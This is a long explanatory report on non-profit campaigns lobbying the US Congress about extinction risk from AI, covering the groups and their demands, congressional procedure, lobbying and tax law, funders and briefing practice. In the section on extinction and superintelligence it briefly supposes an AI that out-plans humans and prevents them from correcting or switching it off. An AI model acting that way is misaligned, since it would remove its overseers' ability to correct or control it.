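# Lobbying the US Congress on the risk of human extinction from AI

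## The groups, their demands and the rules for lobbying Congress

Since 2023 a few non-profit groups have lobbied the United States Congress over the risk that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could wipe out humanity. Their staff meet members of Congress and congressional aides, explain why many AI researchers fear what they are building, and ask for legislation. Some groups want a worldwide ban on AI that outperforms humans at nearly every mental task; others would settle for compulsory testing, outside audits or published safety plans. ControlAI, which started in Britain and wants the ban, began briefing Congress in mid-2025 and is the best documented of these groups.

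Congress has not yet passed a law governing frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, but interest has grown a great deal. By September 2026, dozens of lawmakers in both parties were promoting proposals, according to the Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, though there was little sign that a gridlocked Congress would enact any of them.

The case for working on so slow an institution came early from Jason Green-Lowe, executive director of the Center for AI Policy, which opened in June 2023 and was running out of money when he wrote in 2025. Congress, he argued, is the only body strong enough to override companies worth billions whose decisions also last. A president's order survives until the next president takes office, as happened to Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI. Higher authorities can overrule a court or a state legislature. Congress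 very rarely repeals its own laws. (The last point cuts both ways, since laws are hard to repeal for much the same reasons that they are hard to pass.)

ControlAI needs a longer argument for lobbying Congress, because it wants an international agreement and the executive branch negotiates those. In an April 2026 appeal to donors, *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* (artificial superintelligence), it argues that governments seldom take bold positions unprompted. Officials absorb the views of colleagues, family, the press, voters and legislators, and Congress also controls federal spending. A ban would slow progress in general-purpose AI and give up economic and military advantages, so ControlAI thinks an administration will accept one only if pressure to act comes from many sides at once. By this reasoning, informing a senator is useful even when no bill is advancing.

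All of that assumes that ignorance is the main obstacle. ControlAI says that most of the lawmakers it meets have never had anyone explain the extinction risk to them. Green-Lowe reported much the same about congressional aides, and found it startling. Both were trying to raise money when they wrote, but they were describing different people in different years, and their accounts are plausible.

### Extinction and superintelligence

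The campaign uses "extinction risk" to mean the chance that advanced AI kills all humans. The term excludes harms already here, such as deepfakes or lost jobs, and disasters that would leave survivors. Engineers train AI models on data instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, so they cannot be sure what goals a model has picked up. A model with the wrong goals is a nuisance as long as people can correct it or switch it off. The worry is that a model able to out-plan them would have a reason to prevent this, and perhaps the means. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* states that no method exists to contain or control such a system.

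Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to The Indian Express' *US lawmakers seek new AI rules*. This is one informed person's judgement, since there are no past cases from which to calculate a figure. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), 10% can be shorthand inside a lab for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented, but people outside hear it as they would a 10% chance of an airliner crashing. Some warnings describe disasters short of extinction. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher whom Axios quoted, expects that superintelligence built without better methods would mean permanent loss of control, and that "most people could die" as a result.

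Superintelligence means AI that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank founded in 2014, similarly defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). ControlAI's website defines it as AI more powerful than any individual, company or nation. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, describes swarms of autonomous systems that could outcompete humanity and that no human can control in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*.

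A test of skill leaves open whether someone might one day build such a system safely. Miotti's wording settles that question in advance, since hardly anyone would defend building something that nobody can control, but a regulator would have to work out how to recognise such a system before it exists. The ban that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed in September 2026 covers both ideas. It would apply to systems that exceed human cognitive ability and also to systems able to plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

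The groups most often cite a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit under Dan Hendrycks, released on 30 May 2023. It says that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the signatories, who include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists. The heads of the leading AI laboratories, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, also signed, but no leader of Meta did.

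An advocate with half an hour in a congressional office might well use the statement, because it is short and some of the people who signed it sell AI. But ControlAI reports that most lawmakers had never heard of it before the meeting, and that a single signature from 2023 does not impress them much, because they would expect someone who feared human extinction to keep saying so.

People also tend to read more into the statement than it contains. It gives no probability, date or mechanism, and it proposes no policy. It ranks AI with nuclear war as a priority but does not compare the size of the two risks. CAIS's headline for the release nonetheless described a risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", and ControlAI's home page says top experts call the risk "on par" with it. Signing did not commit anyone to a ban, and the three chief executives continued to build AI.

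### Who asks for what

Miotti founded ControlAI in October 2023. The group ran three campaigns in its first months, one of them against deepfakes, and has worked only on extinction risk since the end of 2024. Connor Leahy, who previously ran the AI start-up Conjecture, directs its American work from Washington. ControlAI asks for a global prohibition on developing superintelligence that would bind American companies and foreign rivals such as China. Development of other AI, including AI for defence, could continue. Miotti (2026) models the international part on the agreements that restrain nuclear weapons, with inspections, monitoring and sanctions for states that break the rules. ControlAI has also drafted an American bill and shared it with offices in both parties.

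The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the oldest of these groups. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000, and for most of its history it did technical research on how to make advanced AI safe. It has since concluded that the research will not be ready in time. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares put the case to the public in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI, whose chief executive is Malo Bourgon, wants an international agreement to halt work towards superintelligence.

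Holly Elmore founded PauseAI US, the American branch of a protest movement that began in the Netherlands in 2023. The group wants a treaty to pause the training of the most powerful AI systems until somebody can show that they are safe. In one respect this goes further than ControlAI's proposed ban on superintelligence, because a pause would stop the next frontier model even if nobody thought it was superintelligent.

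FLI is harder to classify because it supports both a prohibition on superintelligence and far more modest steps. In October 2025 it launched a statement calling for the prohibition to last until there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be developed safely and strong public support for developing it. The signatories ranged from Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser, to Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, said that the proposal was not a ban or moratorium in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures. With conditions that strict, it may differ little from a ban in practice for some years. When the White House considered an AI working group in May 2026, Anthony Aguirre, FLI's president and chief executive, called the idea "enormously encouraging" and asked for government review of powerful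 models before release (Hardin 2026, *White House working group on AI*).

The remaining groups want the development of advanced AI to continue under regulation. CAIS lobbies through a sister organisation, the CAIS Action Fund, which dates from 2023 and had two employees that year, according to Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund*, a profile based on tax filings. Varun Krovi, a former chief of staff on Capitol Hill, runs it, according to the fund's *Action Fund Team*. Its stated purpose, which might surprise readers of the 2023 statement, is to keep American leadership in AI and guard against threats to national security. The fund's *Action Fund Policy Priorities* lists requests that a member of Congress could support without holding any view about extinction, including stricter enforcement of limits on chip exports, a registry of the most advanced AI chips, hardware that disables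 a chip in an unauthorised country, protection for whistleblowers and rules requiring AI providers to know who their customers are.

Encode began in 2020 as a youth organisation under Sneha Revanur, then a teenager, and focuses on transparency and safety rules. It works in the states as well as in Washington. Encode and another group, the Secure AI Project, spent nearly $50,000 between January and mid-March lobbying for a Nebraska bill that would make companies submit safety plans, set up a formal system for managing risk and publish the results, according to the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left*. The AI Policy Network, a Washington advocacy group, wants the government to prepare for AI that matches or exceeds human ability. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, testified on its behalf before a House committee in June 2025.

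Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) has a larger presence. It started in late 2023 with the former congressman Brad Carson as president and Eric Gastfriend as executive director, according to Longterm Wiki's *Americans for Responsible Innovation*, a compiled reference page. On 16 September 2026 it published a letter to the Senate's leaders that best shows what the groups seeking regulation agree on (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The twenty signatories include ARI, the CAIS Action Fund, Encode and FLI, along with consumer and good-government groups such as Consumer Reports and Common Cause. They ask that government, not the companies, set binding safety standards for advanced AI, that the law require independent audits of the models, and that Congress leave states free to go further. They use strong language for such a broad coalition, describing the dangers as catastrophic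 and "plausibly existential".

Bourgon of MIRI signed as an individual, so at least one person who wants a halt is also willing to endorse a weaker minimum demand. ControlAI and PauseAI US are not among the signatories. They may have declined, or they may not have been asked.

The Center for AI Policy's model bill is still a useful, detailed example of such rules. It would have required private audits of the most advanced systems and created a small federal office that could check the auditors' work and block a release. If a developer, the maker of an add-on and a user all contributed to a catastrophe, the victims could sue any of them for the whole loss, so a developer could not escape liability by shifting the blame to a partner with no money. The federal government could sue on the public's behalf, and private groups could sue once their tangible losses reached $1 billion. Green-Lowe wanted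 the government to be able to impose a pause, though he was not asking for one.

ControlAI thinks that most of this misses the point. The group backs no policy that leaves the extinction risk in place, and it lists deregulation and moratoriums on new data centres, the computing sites where companies train and run AI, as examples. A data-centre moratorium has become a popular demand among critics of the industry, and on its face it would slow the companies that ControlAI fears. But an American moratorium would not bind China, and it would not forbid anyone to build superintelligence with the data centres already running.

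ControlAI also has a tactical reason for its narrow message. It expects constant pressure for half-measures and thinks that only people who understand the extinction risk itself will resist that pressure. It cites environmentalism as a warning, saying that the movement attracted everyone who felt warmly about nature and ended up opposing nuclear power. Miotti has said that he keeps the message narrow partly because he does not want a coalition against technology in general.

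Miotti of ControlAI writes that slowing the path to superintelligence would do nothing about the extinction threat. The podcaster Rob Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, wants a slowdown because of that same threat. He argues that if companies paused while their models were near the human level, they could test them properly, check the models' work and improve their methods of control. Delay would be very useful if those methods can improve in a few years, but otherwise it would only postpone the threat. Miotti's "nothing" seems too strong either way, since ControlAI's own plan also needs time to persuade several governments.

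### How a bill gets through Congress, and mostly doesn't

Congress has 100 senators and 435 voting representatives. Each member has a personal staff, and lobbyists call the member and staff together an "office". A chief of staff runs the office and a legislative director oversees policy. Below them, legislative assistants each follow several subjects, and more junior legislative correspondents answer the mail. When a group reports that it has "met an office", the rank of the person it met matters. Green-Lowe conceded that even an unwelcome group can usually get a meeting or two with a correspondent, because humouring it is easier than offending it. He considered repeated meetings with legislative directors and committee lawyers, and requests for advice from them, better evidence that a group was being taken seriously.

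Committees do most of the work on legislation. Their staff, who answer to the chair or to the senior member of the minority party, do much of the drafting. A member can introduce a bill on any subject, but it then goes to the responsible committee, where most bills die without a vote. The chair largely decides which bills get a hearing. The Senate Commerce Committee is important for AI because it oversees the Commerce Department, which houses the government's own AI safety researchers. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, chaired it in 2026. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, so they will take over the committee chairs when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, and their sponsors must reintroduce them.

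A bill that clears committee needs a simple majority in the House. In the Senate it usually needs 60 votes, because a minority can otherwise filibuster, which means prolonging debate to prevent a final vote. If the president vetoes the bill, Congress can override the veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, which is 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes.

Wiblin gives the Democrats 56 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats in the new Congress. If every Democrat voted for an AI bill, it would need four Republican senators to get past the filibuster. Overriding a veto would take eleven Republican senators and as many as 40 House Republicans. Wiblin thinks a bill could probably get past the filibuster. But while Trump opposes binding rules, Wiblin doubts that supporters could override a veto without weakening the bill until it did little.

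Congress can act on AI without passing a standalone law. It has to pass an annual defence bill and the bills that fund the government, and presidents are reluctant to veto these, so members attach smaller measures to them. The Center for AI Policy submitted fifteen proposals for AI safety measures in such bills, several at the invitation of congressional offices. Committees can make company staff testify under oath, and senators can question, delay or reject the president's nominees. In September 2026, House Democrats were also considering a select committee on AI if they won the chamber. None of these routes could deliver a ban on superintelligence, so they are more useful to the groups seeking regulation than to ControlAI, which wants a ban.

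Green-Lowe found that most congressional offices will support a bill only if they think it can pass, so they ask advocates what other groups think of it. An advocate who can name allies and say honestly who opposes the bill is more useful to them than one with a perfect policy.

### What the law counts as lobbying

Tax law limits how much a non-profit may lobby, and the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 determines who must disclose their lobbying to the public. The two laws define lobbying differently, which causes confusion.

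Charities come under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. Their donors can deduct gifts from taxable income, but in return the charities cannot take part in election campaigns and must limit their lobbying. Under the default rule, lobbying may not be a "substantial part" of what a charity does, but the rule does not define "substantial". Since 1976 most charities have been able to choose a numerical test instead by filing a short form under section 501(h).

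Under that test, direct lobbying is a communication to a legislator or an aide that refers to specific legislation and takes a view on it. Grassroots lobbying is a communication to the public that does the same and also urges people to act, for instance by calling their senator. A particular proposal counts as specific legislation even if nobody has introduced it.

Those definitions broadly exclude education. An employee of a charity can tell a Senate aide that superintelligence might kill everyone, and go through the research, without lobbying, but asking for the senator's support for a bill to ban it is lobbying. A charity may also publish a study that favours a bill, provided it presents the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to form their own opinion and does not directly urge them to contact Congress. Technical advice in reply to a committee's written request is also exempt. The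 briefings in this campaign usually end with a request for a specific step, so many would count as lobbying if a charity gave them.

Section 501(h) lets a charity spend a share of its budget on lobbying, and that share shrinks as the charity grows. Here is the calculation for a charity that spends $5 million a year on its charitable work.

| Slice of annual spending | Share allowed for lobbying | Allowance |
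|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| Remaining $3,500,000 | 5% | $175,000 |
| **Total: $5,000,000** | | **$400,000** |

The charity may spend no more than a quarter of the total, here $100,000, on grassroots lobbying. It could spend the whole $400,000 on meetings with members and staff, or $300,000 on meetings and $100,000 on advertisements asking voters to write to Congress. It could not spend $150,000 on the advertisements, even if it held no meetings. A charity that exceeds either limit pays a tax of 25% on the excess, and one that normally exceeds a limit by more than half over four years loses its tax exemption. The total allowance stops growing at $1 million, which a charity reaches when it spends $17 million a year.

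Groups that mean to lobby heavily therefore organise as social welfare organisations under section 501(c)(4). Such a group may lobby without limit in pursuit of its purpose, and it may support candidates so long as elections are not its main activity. Its donors get no tax deduction, and it need not name them publicly, as Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* explains. Some causes have both a charity for research and public education and a 501(c)(4) for lobbying, such as CAIS and its Action Fund.

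ControlAI is a 501(c)(4) in the United States. In Britain, according to its *About Us* page, it is a private company limited by guarantee, a common form for non-profits there, and is not a registered charity. The German parliament's lobby register lists the organisation at an address on Massachusetts Avenue in Washington, with gifts as its main source of money. The entry's financial year runs from February to December 2025, which may mean that the American body was founded early that year, a few months before the briefings began.

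The choice of legal form matters more to ControlAI than to most groups. Its appeal to donors describes a budget of $50 million a year, including $16 million for advertising, and it most often asks supporters to email or call their lawmakers about superintelligence. Under the 501(h) test, a charity of that size could spend $1 million a year on lobbying, of which only $250,000 could go to grassroots lobbying. Advertisements that only described the danger would not count toward the grassroots limit, but advertisements urging people to contact their representatives and demand a ban would use it up almost at once.

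The Lobbying Disclosure Act applies to both charities and 501(c)(4) groups. An organisation must register if it employs a lobbyist and expects to spend more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. The Act defines a lobbyist as someone who makes more than one lobbying contact and spends at least a fifth of their working time for that employer or client on lobbying over three months. An outside firm must register for a client that pays it more than $3,500 in a quarter. Both dollar thresholds have applied since January 2025, and officials will next adjust them for inflation in 2029. Registered groups must report every quarter how much they spent on lobbying and which issues and bills they lobbied on.

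A contact under the Act is any communication with a member or an aide, on behalf of a client or employer, about making, changing or adopting federal legislation. It need not mention a particular bill, so a conversation that the tax rules treat as education may still be reportable. Testimony to a committee and statements to the general public do not count. An organisation can therefore spend millions on advertisements urging voters to write to Congress without having to include the spending in a federal lobbying report.

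## Who pays for the lobbying

A federal lobbying report gives a group's spending but not its donors' names. Some of those names appear in grant databases and the donors' announcements. A few people who grew rich in technology provide most of the money for work on extreme risks from AI, and only a small part of it goes to lobbying.

### The main donors

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It published about $400 million of grants for AI safety in 2025, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants. Much of this pays for research. An older list of its grants, Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, includes about $240,000 for a project on export controls for AI chips at the Institute for Security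 and Technology. Such work may inform Congress without being lobbying. ARI, which does lobby, has received a large contribution from Moskovitz and Tuna on Open Philanthropy's recommendation.

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped to build Skype, gives less but has supported more of the groups in this campaign. His donations funded $51 million of grants in 2024, according to *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 philanthropy overview* (2025). He makes many of his grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which asks outside evaluators to judge the applicants and then lets him adjust the result. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists most of the grants in a round worth $34.33 million. The AI Policy Institute, which polls Americans about AI, was due $1,635,000, the CAIS Action Fund $772,000, the Secure AI Project $520,000 and Encode $516,000. MIRI was due $1,607,000,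 but all except $215,000 of that was a promise to match other people's donations.

FLI has a fortune of its own. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave it tokens of another cryptocurrency worth about $665 million on paper, and it has done little fundraising since. FLI has its own 501(c)(4) and has made a fairly large grant to Encode.

More money is coming. These are the bulletin's figures for five of the larger funders. They cover all AI safety work, including technical research, and several are estimates.

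| Funder | Source of money or type of body | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | Wealthy donors whom it advises | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | A large stake in OpenAI | None | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | Swiss non-profit that also invests in companies | $30 million | $100 million |
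| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Tallinn | $35 million | $30 million |

The forecast for Longview simply doubles its growth in the first half of the year, so it could easily be wrong. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists Moskovitz as well as Tallinn as a source of money for its 2026 round, so the two biggest individual donors are less separate than they were.

Employees of AI companies could soon outspend all the existing funders. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, its staff have pledged shares worth billions of dollars, and the company has promised to match the staff's gifts. No one knows how much of this money will reach groups that lobby Congress.

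### Which money may pay for lobbying

Rich people often give through private foundations, and the tax code penalises a foundation that lobbies or earmarks a grant for lobbying. A foundation may give general support to a charity that lobbies within the legal limits, but it may give to a 501(c)(4) such as ControlAI only for charitable work, such as research. Many donor-advised funds (accounts that let people take the tax deduction now and choose the recipients later) refuse to support 501(c)(4)s, as do many companies that match their employees' gifts.

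A 501(c)(4) therefore depends heavily on individuals willing to give without a tax deduction. A former employee of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) estimated that the restrictions made about 38% of American giving unavailable to it. The same person guessed that direct lobbying gets 2.5% of the money spent on AI safety, or roughly $20 million a year, but thought the true share could be anywhere from 1% to 15%. Meta alone spent $24 million on lobbying in 2024, according to Green-Lowe, CAIP's director.

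Tax status is only a rough guide to what a group does. A commenter on *Stop donating to AI safety research* pointed out that MIRI and PauseAI US are both 501(c)(3) charities, although both campaign publicly. The post's author replied that the distinction still helps donors judge who else is likely to fund a group. An individual's unrestricted $10,000 may do more for a 501(c)(4), which many foundations cannot support, than for a charity with many other possible funders.

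### The rise and fall of the Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy started in 2023 with money from private donors and a small programme called Lightspeed Grants. It aimed to persuade Congress directly, and it told policymakers openly that the risk of extinction was the reason for its proposals. Its first four workers were volunteers with no political experience, and most left soon after it began to hire professionals that winter. By January 2025 it had a team of ten, including two lobbyists who together covered all 535 members of Congress and about 250 committees and subcommittees.

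Money was easy to raise in 2024. Green-Lowe recalled donors writing six-figure cheques after a half-hour video call. He estimated that recruiting someone took 80 hours of work and raising that person's salary took one hour. Then CAIP's funding fell by more than half. In May 2025 he wrote in a public appeal that CAIP needed $1.6 million a year, had about $150,000 in the bank and would have to close within 30 days unless it raised more money.

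Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, MIRI and several smaller funders had all turned CAIP down. None gave Green-Lowe a specific criticism of its work. Some said they had more promising things to fund, some no longer thought politics was an effective route to AI safety, and some had heard from other people that CAIP was a poor investment. He later complained that he had never known what donors expected for their money, such as how many meetings or changes to bills. He wrote that if they had told him in 2023, he might have changed CAIP's work to suit them or declined the job.

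Readers of the appeal offered other explanations. One, who worked in government relations, said press coverage linking AI safety groups to their funders had made federal policy work riskier for prominent donors, but did not know whether it had influenced anyone. Another suspected that funders with investments in AI companies avoided groups that might slow those companies down, but was unsure, and noted that Tallinn had funded CAIP despite being an early investor in Anthropic.

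The appeal failed, and CAIP closed in 2025. The former employee who estimated the lobbying budget began a post-mortem believing funders were broadly against advocacy. After talking to people who knew the funders, the employee gave more weight to CAIP's own mistakes. It had hired too fast and put people in jobs that did not suit them, it lacked technical expertise, and its staff disagreed about its direction. Two of the founding team left early. Nobody the employee spoke to thought CAIP had done harm on balance.

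This is persuasive because it comes from someone with a strong motive to blame the funders. It also fits how the funders spent their money. Longview Philanthropy (2025) counted American policy advocacy among the underfunded areas it supported that year, and Tallinn's 2025 round backed Encode and the CAIS Action Fund. Donors were still willing to fund lobbying, but mostly by groups that asked for less than CAIP, which had proposed a federal office that could block the release of a model.

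### Three researchers for every advocate

Green-Lowe also blamed a wider bias toward research over advocacy. In 2025 he used the websites and LinkedIn pages of American organisations that work on AI governance to count their staff. He found the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers per advocate. He had to guess how some people divided their time, so he put the ratio at between three and four.

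He has not published the list of names, though he offered to show it to people with specific questions. He left out CAIP's ten staff, who were about to lose their jobs. Counting all of them as advocates would lower the ratio to 3.1. He also left out researchers in Britain, many of whom study questions that matter to Washington, and counting them would raise it. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a later essay on the same theme, wrongly applies his figure to the whole of American AI safety. He did not count technical researchers, and adding them would make the ratio much higher.

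A ratio alone does not show that anyone has chosen badly, so Green-Lowe also argued that research on AI policy is useful mainly because it makes advocates more effective. On this view, the value of a researcher depends on how many advocates there are to help. A building firm with a thousand workers gains a lot from employing one surveyor, but a firm with only two workers would do better to have the surveyor help them build. He listed eleven policies that researchers had proposed, often years earlier, but that nobody had drafted in detail or taken to Congress.

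The argument works for research meant to improve a bill. It is weaker for research into whether a bill would help, because that research could keep advocates from working for years on the wrong bill. How easily researchers can change jobs also matters. Green-Lowe thought it worth taking six months to retrain a researcher, but CAIP's own trouble came partly from putting people in jobs that didn't suit them.

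Green-Lowe suspected that funders favour research because their staff used to be researchers. He looked at the staff of five large grantmakers and, counting people with mixed careers as fractions, found the equivalent of 19 people with research backgrounds and five with experience of political advocacy. He chose the fractions himself, and a shortage of political experts does not prove that a decision was wrong. Still, the funders seem to have noticed the shortage too. Open Philanthropy hired a governance specialist in April 2025, and Longview advertised for an AI policy expert in June.

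A better reason for funders to be cautious is that bad advocacy can turn an issue partisan or help to pass a law that is hard to repeal, whereas bad research usually wastes money and does little other damage. Advocacy aimed at both parties can still do harm, because a bad policy can have supporters in both, although someone in the debate over *Shift resources to advocacy now*, another of Green-Lowe's posts, called such advocacy harmless. But AI was going to become a political issue whether or not these groups lobbied, so donors have to compare the risks of careful advocacy with what Congress would do without it.

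A reader raised a harsher objection in the discussion of ControlAI's appeal for money. Early warnings about AI helped inspire the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic, the reader argued, and warning governments could likewise lead them to race for a weapon. ControlAI replied that the founders and researchers had acted as such people usually do, and that a democracy spreads its decisions over many people, who want to stay alive. The reader was unconvinced, and said that politicians seek power by profession. The worry is serious if officials hear only that AI will be powerful. ControlAI also tells them that nobody could control a superintelligence, and a government that believes this has less reason to want one.

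### What ControlAI would do with $50 million

ControlAI had fewer than 15 staff in 2025, and only one of them was working on Congress for most of the five months before its April 2026 appeal. In the appeal, ControlAI did not give its current budget, and it said the $50 million a year was a very rough estimate that could be anywhere from $30 million to $80 million.

Fifty million dollars would pay for about 18 people to brief members of Congress, enough in principle to see every member within three to six months. About six more people would lobby legislators in a few important states, and another six or so would run $16 million of advertising. The rest of the money would more than triple the group's work in Britain and start similar campaigns in the other G7 countries and the European Union. It would also pay for organisers, policy researchers and someone to build relationships with journalists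 and other public figures.

Lobbying Congress would be one of the cheaper parts. ControlAI expects to pay its principal staff around $350,000, so even if all 18 congressional advocates earned that much, their salaries would total $6.3 million. CAIP spent $800,000 for each of its two lobbyists, including support staff and overheads, and at that rate 18 would cost $14.4 million. The advertising costs more than either estimate. A donor who cared only about the briefings could fund them with less than a third of the money, though ControlAI would object that briefings achieve little unless voters and the press are also asking for a ban.

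ControlAI's approach to hiring is almost the reverse of CAIP's. All three of CAIP's government relations staff had at least ten years' experience on Capitol Hill, and Green-Lowe said that the people who applied when he offered lower pay had serious problems. ControlAI says it has succeeded with very junior staff by giving them a number to increase, such as the count of lawmakers who back its campaign statement. In its best example, one employee in Canada who was new to policy briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year. But ControlAI also says that competition for lawmakers' attention is fiercest in the United States. A reader asked how successful the third, fourth and fifth hires there would be at getting meetings. This is the right question to ask about a plan for 18, but it can't be answered from the first employee's record.

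With $500 million a year, ControlAI would double or triple its American policy staff and recruit people with strong networks in Washington. It would expand its advertising team to about 20 people, with salaries of up to $400,000, and fund other groups that share its principles. It thinks the larger budget would raise its chance of securing a ban from about 10% to 30%.

Even the smaller sum is two and a half times the former CAIP employee's estimate for all direct lobbying on AI safety, although much of ControlAI's money would go on other things. That sum is still modest by the standards of American politics. ControlAI estimates that about $400 million was spent on the 2024 campaigns over abortion and about $185 million on those over marijuana. It believes it can manage with less because hardly anyone wants humanity to die out, so it should face less organised opposition. That seems optimistic,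 because a company can agree that extinction would be bad and still spend heavily to defeat a ban on its main project.

### Donors with a stake in AI

Several of these donors also own, or have owned, stakes in AI companies. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, a $124 million round announced in May 2021. Moskovitz and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, the Swiss non-profit now called Macroscopic, also invested. Including the OpenAI Foundation, four of the five funders in the table above have had a financial link to a leading AI company, either directly or through their main donor. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and now works at the company.

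Some people in the AI safety movement think that donors' investments in AI companies make them too gentle with those companies. Critics outside the movement suspect the donors of buying regulation that will hurt their companies' rivals. Moskovitz is giving away most of his fortune, so simple greed is an unlikely motive. It seems more likely that people who helped start a company in the hope that it would be responsible still think it is, and prefer to fund groups that agree.

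In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was financing the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid the salaries of fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. Legally this is not lobbying, since a fellow works for the office, not the donor. But few people in congressional offices understand AI, and a fellow who drafts a senator's questions or summarises a bill may have more influence than a visiting lobbyist. Critics cited by Politico feared that the programme would steer Congress towards speculative disasters and away from present harms, and towards licensing rules that suited the leading companies. Horizon said it does not set a policy agenda for its fellows.

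That December, Politico reported that companies including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI were similarly helping to pay for AI fellows in the Senate, through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. People worried about extinction are therefore not the only outsiders who fund expertise in Congress. Members of Congress who object to this funding could hire more experts of their own.

Green-Lowe complained that grantmakers, who had few political experts of their own, sometimes took advice on Washington from people who had just arrived there on a first fellowship.

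Few people recommend the grants, too. Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares of MIRI were among the twelve evaluators in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, in which MIRI was one of the larger recipients. This gives the appearance of a conflict of interest, though the six-person panel on which both men sat contributed only $46,000 of MIRI's $1.6 million. A separate panel of three contributed nearly all the rest.

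ControlAI's own funding became an issue in September 2026, after TIME reported that the group had written a British bill to ban superintelligence and consulted on the American one from Sanders and Casar. Some critics said at first that it had drafted both. The Guardian described ControlAI as funded by Tallinn, and Wired said that it had his support. ControlAI does not appear in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's published list for 2025, but the list is incomplete and Tallinn can make grants outside the fund. Tallinn probably does support ControlAI, but neither publication gave an amount, and it is not public whether he provides most of its budget or a small part.

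Critics then argued that the American bill would protect Tallinn's investment in Anthropic. The bill covers systems that someone could easily modify into a superintelligence, which could be a particular problem for companies that publish their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic keeps its weights private. But the bill would also forbid Anthropic to build superintelligence, and it is hard to see how that would enrich its shareholders. Tallinn also signed FLI's call for a prohibition, which seems an unlikely way to protect his shares.

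ControlAI could settle part of the argument by publishing its donors and how much they gave. It names openness as one of its principles, but its website does not list its donors. It is not set up to take small donations and asks individuals to get in touch if they are thinking of giving $100,000 or more, so its critics are right that it currently relies on rich people.

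## How a briefing is arranged and conducted

The most detailed advice on briefing lawmakers about extinction risk comes from Britain. Leticia García Martínez, who leads ControlAI's work with parliamentarians there, set it out in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025) and *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2026). The lawmakers she briefed all sat in the House of Commons, the House of Lords or the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. American volunteers also use her lessons, sometimes without knowing that they come from British meetings. The *Meeting Cheat Sheet*, a one-page guide for people visiting Congress, wrongly describes her 140 meetings as "congressional briefings".

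*Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* is a good first-hand account of such meetings. It is a conversation between two people who use the pseudonyms Orpheus and hath. Orpheus, who was working at CAIS, had between 50 and 70 meetings with congressional aides in May and June 2023. Congress has heard a lot more about AI since then, but its offices still work in much the same way.

### Getting the meeting

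An advocate without contacts in Congress starts with email, usually to the legislative assistant who covers technology rather than to the member. Orpheus sent many of these aides the same short message, with a line or two about CAIS and a mention of the response Orpheus was preparing to the Commerce Department's request for views on holding AI developers accountable. A surprising number replied. ChatGPT was six months old, and aides badly wanted someone to explain it. Orpheus doubted that any other subject would have produced so many meetings.

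García Martínez had no contacts in Parliament either. She first looked for people with a known interest in AI, which was slow, and then began writing to others as well. When they didn't answer she kept writing, because she thought an overworked office deals with whatever is at the top of its inbox. Nobody got angry, and some people thanked her. She tried to end each meeting by asking which colleague might be interested. All of this should work in Washington too, though many more lobbyists there compete for each office's attention.

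CAIP also used events to find aides who had never heard of it. It held panels on AI and music, education or national security, and happy hours where aides could meet researchers. Green-Lowe said his staff then met with most of the people responsible for AI policy in the House and Senate for half an hour about once a quarter.

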